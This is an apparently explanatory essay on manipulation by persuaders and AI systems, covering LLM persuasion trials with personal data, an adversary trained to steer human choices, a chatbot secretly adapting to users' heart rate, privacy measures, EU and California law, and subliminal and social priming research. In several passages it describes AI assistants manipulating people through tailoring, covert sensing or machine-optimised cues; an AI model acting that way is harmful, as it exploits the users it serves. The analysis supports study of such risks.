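The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. In half of the debates, the opponent got the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, people had 81% higher odds of coming to agree more with their opponent than in debates between two humans without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information,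 GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% compared with humans, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Humans did no better with the information than without it.

In the 2025 experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a conversation. In the first, the model's instructions included the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In the second, the researchers trained models on past conversations together with nine demographic and political facts about each participant. In the third, a reward model with access to all this information chose each reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain was about a twentieth of the 8.3-point effect of telling a model to be as persuasive as it can.

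### What could reconcile the trials

Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the conflict to differences in what researchers mean by personalisation, but differences in what they compare it with may matter just as much. In most of their studies, Matz and colleagues compared an ad that matched a person's trait with one that did not. In the example above, that comparison gives a difference of 5 points, because matched messages shift people by 7 on average and mismatched ones by 2, but the true gain from tailoring is only 2. The Rome study made a fairer comparison, with generic ads, but it chose each person's generic ad at random from five that ChatGPT wrote from a bare prompt, whereas a professional would have looked for the best one and sent that.

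As the example suggests, a badly matched message can also do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals aimed at the reader's demographic group and appeals aimed at the wrong group. Appeals aimed at the wrong group did worst in both studies, while those aimed at the right group beat the generic ones in only one. In that study, the human writers wrote for their own demographic group, and in the other they had to write for several groups.

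The trials also measured different things. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad was or how much they would pay, while Hackenburg and Margetts, Salvi and colleagues and the 2025 experiments asked people for their opinions before and after. People may well like an ad that seems to suit them without changing their minds.

Richer data might explain some of the differences, since demographics gave Park and colleagues' simulations almost no information about individuals. But it can't explain all of them, because Salvi and colleagues found a large gain with only six demographic facts.

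A difference in how much the model could say could explain both Salvi's result and the 2025 experiments. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument carefully. The models in the 2025 experiments could write at length, and the most persuasive ones made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. With that much room, a persuader can give everyone both message A and message B. If the weaker message does no harm, type 1 people shift by at least 8 points and type 2 people by at least 6, as much as with perfect tailoring, and the persuader never has to identify anyone's type. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it would not account for Hackenburg and Margetts's result unless their untargeted messages also contained enough arguments to appeal to most readers.

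Chance is another possible explanation. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). On questions where people already had strong opinions, GPT-4's lead with personal information was not significant. The 2025 experiments were far larger and their estimate much more precise. Until someone repeats Salvi's design with more people, a gain of less than one point is the better estimate of what a short profile adds to a political conversation. The gain could well be larger for products like holidays, which people want for different reasons.

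### Adversaries that learn from each response

All these trials tested a profile that the persuader had in advance. A persuader can also start without a profile and learn about the person from their reactions. An ordinary chatbot already does this to some extent, because it reads each of the person's replies before writing its own. So the personalisation arm of the 2025 experiments measured only what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person.

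Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an adversary that learns in this way, though it used rewards and symbols instead of words. They first recorded people doing simple tasks under ordinary conditions, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. Then they trained the adversary to steer the network's choices towards a goal, and tried it on real people.

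In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose one of two squares on a screen and earned a cent whenever the chosen square carried a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would carry one. Its goal was to get people to pick a particular square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. People picked the target square 70% of the time, although equal rewards would suggest about 50%. The adversary rewarded the target early, until the person was used to choosing it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so people missed most of those rewards.

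An accurate model of human choice made the adversary much more effective. The simulated human chose the target square 76% of the time when the adversary was trained on human data, but only 58% of the time when it was trained on a standard learning algorithm.

Another task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot in the early rounds, especially to people who had invested little, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. The researchers also trained an adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and it succeeded, so the same method can produce a fair outcome.

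In a third task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. Here the adversary got no feedback about the individual and could control only when the rare symbols appeared. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The adversary did not know anyone's age, politics or personality in any of these tasks. In the first task and the trust game, everything it knew about a person came from how that person had just played, which it interpreted using a model of how other people play. The experiments do not show how much this feedback helped, because none compared the same task with and without it. The stakes were also tiny, and the adversary never had to argue anyone out of a belief. The simulated people were somewhat easier to steer than real ones.

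The nearest equivalent in conversation is a small experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size at each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 of these conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the data. These counts cover all four of each person's conversations, but the researchers told participants about the sensors before the third. Until then, the sensing was secret. Once told, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that the effect on their opinions shrank.

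Wei and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions as well as giving it heart-rate data, so the data may have contributed little. The chatbot with the data also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be enough to explain the difference. The study is far too small to estimate the size of any effect, but it shows that a chatbot can adapt to signals that people do not know they are giving.

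### Why profile trials do not settle long interactions

The two-message example shows how much learning from reactions could matter. Suppose the persuader meets each person ten times, to influence ten separate purchases, and each person responds best to the same message every time. Sending A to everyone gives a total shift of 50 points per person. Choosing the message with a profile that is right 70% of the time gives 55. A persuader with no profile could send A the first time and see how each person reacts. If one reaction were enough to identify a person's type, it would send the right message the other nine times, for a total of 5 + 9 × 7 = 68.

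Real reactions are much noisier than this. A person may not buy because the message failed, because she had no money that day or because she never read it, so a persuader might need dozens of attempts to learn what works on her. Few experiments have had that many. Most of those described here lasted a few minutes, and the persuader never met the same person again. A chatbot companion or shopping assistant might talk with someone every day for years. It could also plan a sequence of moves, as the adversary in the trust game did when it paid generously at first and stopped at the end. The usual trials compare single messages or single conversations, so they can't detect that kind of strategy.

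Long interactions may also not favour the persuader so much. In the 2025 experiments, letting a reward model choose each reply based on the conversation so far made commercial models only slightly more persuasive. People also learn. In the quiz, Claude's influence declined once they noticed its wrong answers. And a model trained on ordinary behaviour may predict badly once the adversary has pushed someone into an unusual situation, as Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. The decisive experiment would run for months and compare two versions of the same system, only one of which remembers how each person reacted.

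If learning from reactions turns out to matter more than profiles, restricting the sale of personal data would stop only some of these attacks. The mill's agent could no longer buy the date the baker's rent is due, but an assistant she talks to every day could work it out from which days she sounds worried.

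## Limiting the data that manipulators can use

A persuader who tailors messages depends on a series of steps, from collecting data about a person to learning from her reactions. Each way of limiting data blocks only part of this process.

| Measure | What the manipulator loses | What the manipulator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Raw traces such as purchases and locations | Whatever other people's data suggest about her |
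| Deleting | Records still on file | Copies sold earlier, and models already trained on the records |
| Processing on her own device | Access to the raw data | Any influence the program itself has over her |
| Banning certain uses | Permission to pick messages by certain traits | The data, and the chance to break the rule unnoticed |
| Adding noise | Confidence about any one person's traits | Accurate averages for large groups |

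A ban on using data for persuasion suits data that a company needs for another purpose, such as a pharmacy's prescription records. But it is hard to enforce, because people who see an advertisement usually can't tell why they were shown it.

Processing data on the device protects people from outsiders but not from whoever wrote the program. Suppose the baker's budgeting app works out on her phone that she runs short of cash in the last week of each month. If that result never leaves the phone, the mill's agent can't buy it. But if the app's maker takes a commission from the mill, the app can show her the mill's offer on the 27th without sending her data anywhere.

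### Randomising each answer

Noise is the only one of these measures whose protection can be stated as a number. In local differential privacy, a person's device randomises each answer before sending it, so nobody else ever holds the true one. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure Q has ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true answers i and j and any report y,

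Pr[Q(i) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Q(j) = y].

When ε is zero, each possible report has the same probability whatever the truth is, so the report reveals nothing. The larger ε is, the more the report can reveal.

The simplest such procedure is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. She therefore gives the true answer 75% of the time and the false one 25% of the time, so a yes from her is not proof that the true answer is yes. The tutorial *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) calculates that this gives ε = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. For a yes-or-no question, the highest rate of true answers that a given ε allows is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Answering truthfully less often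 than that would protect the person more but make the survey's data less useful.

To see what this does to a manipulator, write his belief about a trait as odds. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the report = odds before × Pr(report if she has the trait) / Pr(report if she doesn't).

The definition keeps the last fraction between e^−ε and e^ε, so no single report can shift the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. If the odds start even, they can reach at most e^ε to 1, so the manipulator's best guess is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That limit is 73% when ε is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4.

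In the earlier example with two messages and two equally common types of people, tailoring helped the persuader only if he guessed a person's type correctly more than 60% of the time. To keep his accuracy below that, e^ε must be less than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ε must be less than ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Below this value, his best choice is to ignore the report and send message A to everyone. The 60% comes from invented numbers, and if the messages' effects differed more between types, the noise would need to be stronger.

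The guarantee limits only what a report adds to what the manipulator already believed. If 80% of a shop's customers are type 1, a manipulator who guesses type 1 for everyone will be right 80% of the time before anyone reports anything. A report with an ε of 0.41 could raise the odds that a customer is type 1 from 4:1 to 6:1, or from 80% to 86%.

### How repeated reports use up the protection

Most phones report more than once. The survey *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (2020) gives the basic rule that the ε values of several reports add up. Three reports at 0.41 each have a combined ε of about 1.2. If all three point the same way, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to 3.4 to 1 and makes the guess 77% likely to be right.

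Noisy reports often disagree, so the average loss is smaller than this worst case. The manipulator can still take a majority vote. If each report is true 60% of the time, with fresh noise each time and even odds at the start, he does this well:

| Reports about the same trait | His best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

According to *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), if one accepts a small chance of a worse leak, the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports, rather than in proportion to it. Even randomised response can't do better than that, so enough reports will always give the trait away.

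One remedy is to fix a total ε and divide it among the reports. If ten reports must stay within a total of 0.41, each can have only about 0.04, which means each is true about 51% of the time. Another remedy is for the device to randomise its answer once and repeat that answer whenever anyone asks. Repetition then reveals nothing new, but only while the trait and the questions stay the same. If a phone reports where its owner shops, when she sleeps and what she searches for, each answer may reveal a little about the same underlying trait.

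### What a manipulator can learn without her data

Local differential privacy is designed to hide individuals' data while letting companies study groups. Suppose 30% of people have some trait, and everyone reports truthfully 60% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% will say yes. An analyst can work back from that to the 30%, and with a million people the typical error is about a quarter of a percentage point. The analyst can learn in the same way which habits go with which traits, and use that to guess whether someone has a trait they never reported.

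*Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions* (2018) describes people who ask a service for nearby shops and want to hide whether they are male or female. If men and women tend to be in different places, a person's location is also evidence of their sex. Advertisers can buy similar inferences without doing any statistics themselves. The research group AI Forensics documents that the social network X lets advertisers target "follower look-alikes", people who resemble an account's followers.

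A person can't opt out of these inferences, because other people supplied the data behind them. But the inferences still depend on some information about her, and demographic facts alone barely helped Park and colleagues' simulations. Someone who reveals little is therefore harder to profile, even when the manipulator has excellent data about everybody else.

People reveal much more in conversation, as Park and colleagues' interviews showed. Adding noise doesn't help there, because a chatbot can't advise someone about a rash if her phone randomly reports a broken ankle instead. An assistant that erased its memory after every conversation couldn't learn over months which approach works on her, but it could still adapt within each conversation.

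Some influence needs no personal data, so even deleting every personal profile would not prevent it. The mill agent's false midnight deadline would hurry most people, and he could have learned it from a sales manual. In the large 2025 trials, models were almost as persuasive without personal information as with it. In one of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, the adversary caused extra mistakes without any feedback about the individual.

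### Targeting rules in Europe

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 puts several of these limits into law for online political advertising. A campaign may use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement only if it meets three conditions. Whoever decides how to use the data must have collected it from the person herself, which excludes profiles bought from data brokers. She must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. The campaign may not profile her using special categories of data, such as health, religion or political opinions, even if she agrees. *New regulations on transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a notice from the Polish data protection authority (UODO), adds that the ban on profiling also covers sensitive traits a company has only inferred.

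The regulation also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age, and people who refuse consent must have an equivalent way to use the service without political advertisements. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers. The definition of political advertising covers messages delivered "by any means", which seems wide enough to include a party's chatbot. But the targeting rules mainly concern who receives an advertisement, and it is unclear how far they apply to a chatbot that changes its argument as a voter types.

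The regulation has applied in full since October 2025, but Meta and Google chose to stop running political advertisements in the EU. The website Pulse-Z reports that Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and that both companies complained of legal uncertainty. Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of what happens when most paid, targeted political advertising disappears.

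In the first nine months of 2025, actors linked to the ruling party, Fidesz, had spent 9.2 million euros on political advertisements on the two companies' platforms, 87% of the Hungarian total. *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), a report by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, found that most advertisements disappeared after the shutdown but many still got through. Some advertisers relaunched each advertisement as soon as Meta removed it. Others disguised the message, as in a cartoon where a fox warns the animals on the banks of the Tisza about a property tax (the opposition party was called TISZA). Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* counted 183 political advertisements that one pro-government group ran on Meta's platforms after the shutdown, worth at least 200,000 euros. Meta classified 84% of them as political, but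 often only after many voters had seen them.

Fidesz and its allies also switched to methods that don't require profiles of individual voters. They published many short videos, used AI to generate frightening scenes of war, and benefited from a network of about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles. Fidesz lost the election with 36% of the vote. Political Capital takes that share as a sign that the campaign had a significant effect, but a party that had governed for 16 years would have had many loyal voters anyway.

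Journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz judged that the shutdown was positive overall, despite the deepfakes that still circulated (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). They may be right, since one side had bought most of the advertising. But the platforms dropped political advertisements entirely, so we can't tell from this election what effect the EU's targeting rules would have on a platform that still accepted such advertisements.

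The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people advertisements on any subject based on profiling with special categories of personal data, such as political opinions, trade union membership and health. In AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025), researchers searched X's public record of advertisements, which lists the keywords advertisers used, and found that the energy company TotalEnergies had targeted its advertisements to exclude people interested in Green politicians and environmental activists. Euronews (2025) reports that nine organisations also said in a July 2025 complaint that McDonald's could exclude users who had engaged with keywords about its trade union or antidepressants.

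The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, in its first decision of this kind under the Digital Services Act. But eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists grounds other than the ban on targeting advertisements with special categories of data, including a misleading verification badge and faults in the public record of advertisements. The ban also doesn't cover personality, so a travel company may still show one advertisement to extraverts and another to introverts.

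### Deletion in California

California has gone furthest in letting people remove data that others already hold. Under its Delete Act, a resident can file a single deletion request with the state, and data brokers, companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly, must obey it. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, runs the platform for these requests, called DROP.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that a resident enters identifiers such as her email address and phone number, and the platform hashes each one, scrambling it into a code. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and compares the codes, so it learns whom a request concerns only if it already has her details. If a code matches, the broker must delete what it holds about her within 45 days, and keep deleting it if it collects it again. If the code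 matches several people, the broker may keep the data but not sell or share it. *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that brokers will have 30 days from January 2027.

Brokers had to start processing deletion requests in August 2026. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data on 99% of them, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70%. The brokers report these deletion figures themselves. The state has proposed rules for independent audits, and Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* gives November 2028 as the deadline for the first ones.

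Between 1% and 2% of Californians have signed up. That is not much more than the roughly 1% who used the older right in its first year, when they had to write to every broker separately, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California launches one-click system to delete personal data from hundreds of brokers*. Even a ten-minute request protects few people if each person has to make it, and those who don't make it may be the ones who most need protection.

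DROP doesn't cover public records or information that someone gave a company directly, so she can't use it to delete what she has told a chatbot. For that she has to ask the company itself, under a separate law. From January 2027, the same law will also let her demand that ordinary businesses delete data they bought about her. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) calls the current exception for bought data a loophole, since businesses routinely add such data to their customer records.

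These figures count deleted records and don't show whether anyone has become harder to manipulate. In principle, researchers could test that fairly simply by helping a random half of a group file deletion requests, then comparing how many scam calls and tailored offers each half received and how often people fell for them.

### What people lose when they withhold data

Personal data also makes assistants useful. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example of the child with a food allergy, an assistant with the family's medical records could have prevented the harm. An assistant that received correct information about the allergy only 60% of the time would be dangerous, so the level of noise that makes tailoring ineffective in the two-message example would also remove much of the benefit.

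Limiting data can also weaken protection against fraud. When California opened its platform, Biometric Update's *California consumer protection tool cuts off sale of personal data* raised the question of how identity checks and fraud prevention would work with less data. A bank that knows a customer's habits can question a strange payment. Similarly, software that guards someone against manipulation may need to know what she usually believes and buys.

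Processing data on the device avoids part of this conflict, because an assistant can use the medical records without its maker receiving them. The user then has to trust the program instead of the company's servers, and she needs some way to check that it doesn't serve someone else's interests. Strict limits harm her least when whoever holds the data gives her nothing in return. For example, the baker's accountant needs to know when her rent is due, but the mill's agent doesn't.

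## Subliminal and nonconscious influence

An attacker who could influence people without their noticing would need no data about them and would face no counterarguments. People have worried about this since at least the 1950s, but this worry combines three claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | What is supposed to happen | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Masked priming | People respond faster to a word or number after a related one that flashed by too briefly to see | The hidden item activates related ideas, or a response the person has learned to give to it |
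| Subliminal persuasion | A hidden brand name or message changes what people buy or choose | The message brings one way of meeting an existing want to mind |
| Social priming | A cue that people can see but think irrelevant changes what they do later | The cue makes an idea easier to think of, and thinking of a behaviour makes people likelier to do it |

Only masked priming has solid evidence behind it, and it is also the least useful to an attacker.

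### Masked priming

In a typical experiment, a screen shows a word for about a twentieth of a second, then a row of symbols, called a mask, that stops people from seeing the word. A second word then appears, and they react to it as fast as they can. People recognise "dog" slightly sooner after a hidden "cat" than after a hidden "book".

The usual explanation for subliminal priming is that memory links related ideas, so activating one partly activates the others. A rival explanation is that people learn to link particular stimuli with particular responses, regardless of meaning. In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press a key to show whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster when a hidden number shown just before it was on the same side of 5. But the hidden numbers also appeared visibly during the experiment, so people might have learned which key went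 with which digit. When Damian (2001) hid only items that never appeared visibly, the effect disappeared.

*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) pooled 156 experimental conditions from 54 studies to test whether hidden words influence people through their meaning or through learned responses. When people sorted items into categories, the average effect size was 0.80. It was 1.08 when the hidden items also appeared visibly and 0.57 when they did not, so learned responses explain part of the effect. But some of it remained even for large categories such as animals, where nobody could have prepared a response to every member. There was also an effect of 0.47 when people only had to recognise words or read them aloud. Learned responses can't explain that effect, because related and unrelated hidden words call for the same response in those tasks,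 so people do seem to process the meaning of words they can't see.

Some participants may have glimpsed the hidden items. Many of the studies checked this by asking people to identify the items, and the effects were larger where people identified them more accurately. For sorting tasks, the analysis still gives an effect of 0.44 where people could only guess.

These effect sizes look large because Van den Bussche and colleagues divided the average gain in speed by how much that gain varied from person to person. An average gain of 10 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds would give an effect size of 0.80, though nobody would feel any difference. The effect is also brief. According to Psych Web's online textbook page *Subliminal Perception*, it lasts about a tenth of a second for words, and nobody has demonstrated a lasting effect of stimuli that people cannot detect.

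### Hidden messages that sell things

James Vicary, an American market researcher, did much to popularize the idea that hidden messages can sell things. In 1957 he claimed that flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a cinema, too quickly for the audience to notice, had greatly increased Coke sales. According to Psych Web, he told the magazine *Advertising Age* in 1962 that he had made the study up to win customers for his failing business.

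The story kept circulating after the confession, and companies sold cassettes with inaudible messages that were supposed to improve memory or help people stop smoking. A review for the US Department of Defense concluded in 1990 that neither theory nor experiments supported the tapes. In 1991, Greenwald and colleagues tested tapes for memory and for self-esteem, and deliberately mislabeled half of them. The tapes improved neither. More than a third of the listeners still believed that they had improved, and the improvement they perceived depended on the printed label, not the recording.

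*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) is still the standard summary of the advertising research. It covers 23 comparisons from nine articles in which people were shown a hidden brand name or picture and then chose a product, picked an advertisement or said what they would buy. Trappey excluded Vicary's study because it lacked the statistics needed to compute an effect.

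The average correlation between seeing the hidden message and choosing the product was 0.0585. If half of all people chose the product, this would correspond to about 53% of those who saw the message choosing it, compared with 47% of those who did not. Trappey called this very little effect, and it may be an overestimate. Twenty of the 23 comparisons gave no statistically significant support. Ten came from a single article about snacks, which asked people what they intended to buy rather than what they bought.

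The best-known evidence on the other side came ten years later. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, while people worked on a computer task, and then asked them to choose a drink. Thirsty people chose Lipton Ice more often if they had been shown the hidden name, but people who weren't thirsty did not. A second experiment, which made some participants thirsty, found the same pattern. On this account, a hidden message can only steer someone who already has a want towards one way of satisfying it.

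In 2011, Verwijmeren, Karremans, Stroebe and Wigboldus reported the effect again, this time only in thirsty people who did not already drink the brand out of habit. Two of the three original researchers took part, so this was not an independent replication, and all these experiments were small. A large preregistered replication by independent researchers would be much stronger evidence. If the finding is right, an attacker would still have to reach people when they wanted something and had no favourite. A delivery app might manage that using weather data and each customer's order history.

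### Visible cues and the attempts to repeat them

Social priming would be far more useful to an attacker, because the cue doesn't have to be hidden. In a well-known experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) had people unscramble sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "retired". They then walked down the corridor more slowly than people who had unscrambled neutral sentences. In another study, people did 13% better on a trivia quiz after the word "professor" than after the words "soccer hooligans". If such effects were real and as large as reported, anyone who chose the pictures on a website could influence its users without giving them an argument to assess.

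Doyen and colleagues tried to repeat the walking experiment in 2012. Participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters knew what result to expect, which suggests that the experimenters' expectations had produced the effect. Psych Web defends the original experiment by arguing that Doyen's participants saw so many words about old age that most of them noticed, and that noticing can destroy the effect. But that does not explain why the effect depended on what the experimenters knew.

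One failed replication proves little, so Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked for every close replication, meaning one that follows the original procedure as exactly as possible. They found 70, covering 49 different findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average and the replications had 434. The average effect in the original studies was a Cohen's d of 0.72, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In 94% of the replications, the effect was smaller than in the original study.

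| Who did the repeat | Repeats | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect found by independent teams runs from −0.03 to 0.03. If none of the effects were real, about one replication in 40 would be significant in the original direction by chance, so zero out of 52 would not be surprising. Defenders of social priming put the true effect at 0.37. A study with 126 participants, the median for the replications, would detect an effect that size slightly more than half the time, so about 28 of the 52 should have succeeded if they were right.

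One reply from defenders is that the effects depend on culture, setting and wording, so a replication can fail because some unknown condition was different. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that all 52 independent replications would have had to run into such a condition. A better answer is that, in their data, the independent results varied no more than random sampling would produce, whereas an effect that worked in some places and not in others should have produced a wider spread.

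Another reply is that the independent teams lacked the skill of the original researchers. More than 160 people worked on those replications, so the skill would have to be very rare.

The strongest objection is that the independent teams retested only 35 findings and may have picked ones they already doubted. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that the 35 are not a random sample, but argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in the effect. They may also have missed some replications, because they searched only one database, in spring 2020, and added a few studies later.

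The original authors' success in 12 of their 18 repeats still needs explaining. The original authors may know details of the procedure that aren't in the published article. They may also, without intending to deceive, make the same flexible choices that produced the first result, such as reporting only the outcomes that worked. Preregistration restricts those choices, and only 1 of the 27 preregistered repeats was significant in the original direction, compared with 11 of the 43 others. But at least 26 of the independent repeats also lacked preregistration, and all of them failed, so the freedom to make such choices can't by itself explain the original authors' successes.

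### Why a larger review reached the opposite conclusion

A year earlier, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies, found an average effect of 0.37, and called priming a real and robust phenomenon. The two teams disagree because they averaged different studies. Dai's team included every qualifying study they could find, most of them original experiments with small samples. Mac Giolla's team included only replications, where the prediction and the procedure were already fixed.

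The difference matters because researchers tend to publish successes. Suppose a cue has no effect, and many researchers each test it on 63 people. About one study in 40 will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. If only those studies are published, their average effect will be about 0.6, not far below the 0.72 of the real original studies. Adding more such studies makes the average more precise but no more accurate. Researchers who try several outcomes and several analyses can get a significant result much more often than one time in 40, so chance findings could fill a literature.

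Dai and colleagues knew about this problem and tried several corrections, which gave very different answers.

| Assumption | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Adjusting for small studies' larger effects, milder method | 0.29 |
| The same, stricter method | 0.15 |
| Most studies stay unpublished unless significant in either direction | 0.27 |
| Most studies stay unpublished unless significant in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
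| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

The choice between 0.27 and 0.03 depends on whether researchers publish significant effects in the wrong direction as readily as those in the right direction. Dai and colleagues assume that they do, because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones. But a researcher who predicts that words about old age slow people down has more reason to publish slow walking than fast walking, and the negative effects show only that some unwelcome results were published. The assumption behind the 0.03 is deliberately severe, however, and another method still estimated an effect of 0.14 when it treated supportive studies as 10,000 times likelier to be published. These methods model which studies get published, and none of them can fully correct for flexible choices researchers make within a study.

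Dai and colleagues point out that the preregistered studies provide only 13 effects, and that most came from replications, where researchers also have choices to make and may find failures easier to publish. They're right that 13 effects are inconclusive by themselves, since the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24. But the 52 independent repeats point the same way with far more participants.

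A later blog post, Replication Index's *Priming*, criticized the 2023 review at length. No journal has reviewed the post, and its author reports that two were not interested in a critique. It complains, among other things, that the review gives no prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. The post doesn't give one either, but the variances that Dai and colleagues report in the review imply a range of roughly −0.4 to 1.2. Someone who picked a new cue could therefore easily get no effect or the opposite of the intended one. An attacker needs a particular cue that works, and an average over hundreds of different cues doesn't identify one.

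Replication Index also objects that 84% of the effects came from cues that people could see, and that only about 38% came from studies that questioned participants carefully afterwards about what they had noticed. A visible cue may work in ordinary ways, for example by hinting at what the experimenter wants. So even if 0.37 were correct, it would be weak evidence of influence outside awareness. The review contains 136 effects from hidden cues, averaging 0.41, but they come from the same literature and are probably affected by the same selection.

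### A machine that can run millions of trials

Psychologists thought up these cues by hand and tried each on a few dozen people. A company with millions of users could have software generate cues, test them all and keep the best. The failed replications don't show that such a search would find nothing.

Much of what it found would be noise, though. Suppose the software tries a thousand useless cues on 126 people each. By luck alone, the best of them will appear to have an effect of nearly 0.6. That effect will disappear when the cue is tested on new people, so only a careless operator who skipped this second test would be misled.

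If the cues do have small real effects, searching for the strongest can be worthwhile. The independent repeats suggest that the true effects of social primes vary with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. If the cues in the search were similar, the best of a thousand would have a standardized effect of about 0.03, enough to turn an even choice into roughly 51 to 49. A psychologist would need about 35,000 participants to detect that reliably. Nobody in this literature has had nearly that many for each cue, but a large platform does. Among ten million people making an even choice, an effect of 0.03 would move about 120,000.

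That calculation covers only the kinds of cue that psychologists have thought of. It leaves out stimuli no person would design, such as images that a machine has optimised pixel by pixel, and cues that software chooses separately for each user. The effect of masked priming may last only a tenth of a second, but software that controls the screen can flash a word just before the user presses a button. Reaction-time experiments can't show whether a prime that slightly speeds up a "yes" would ever get a "yes" from someone who was going to say "no".

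A system optimised only for results might well abandon hidden cues. Commercial chatbots shifted people's opinions by openly arguing with them, and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people's choices by giving them visible rewards on a schedule they couldn't see. The realistic form of nonconscious influence may be a pattern spread over many visible events that are each harmless on their own.

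Hidden words are also easier to catch than ordinary pictures chosen to influence people. Anyone who records a screen can find a hidden word by looking through the frames. To find out that software chose an ordinary background picture because it makes people spend more, an investigator would have to compare what many users saw and what they did next.

### What the EU bans and what a regulator would have to prove

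Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

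Suppose the mill's ordering app flashes the mill's name for 40 milliseconds before the baker chooses a supplier, and she signs the five-year contract. The regulator would first have to show that an AI system is involved, because the ban might not apply if a programmer had simply written the flash into the app. It would then have to show that the flash is beyond her consciousness. Researchers would test this by asking people to identify the hidden word and checking whether they do better than chance. The answer may differ between people, since thresholds of perception vary a good deal, as a US official told a 1980s congressional hearing on subliminal communication.

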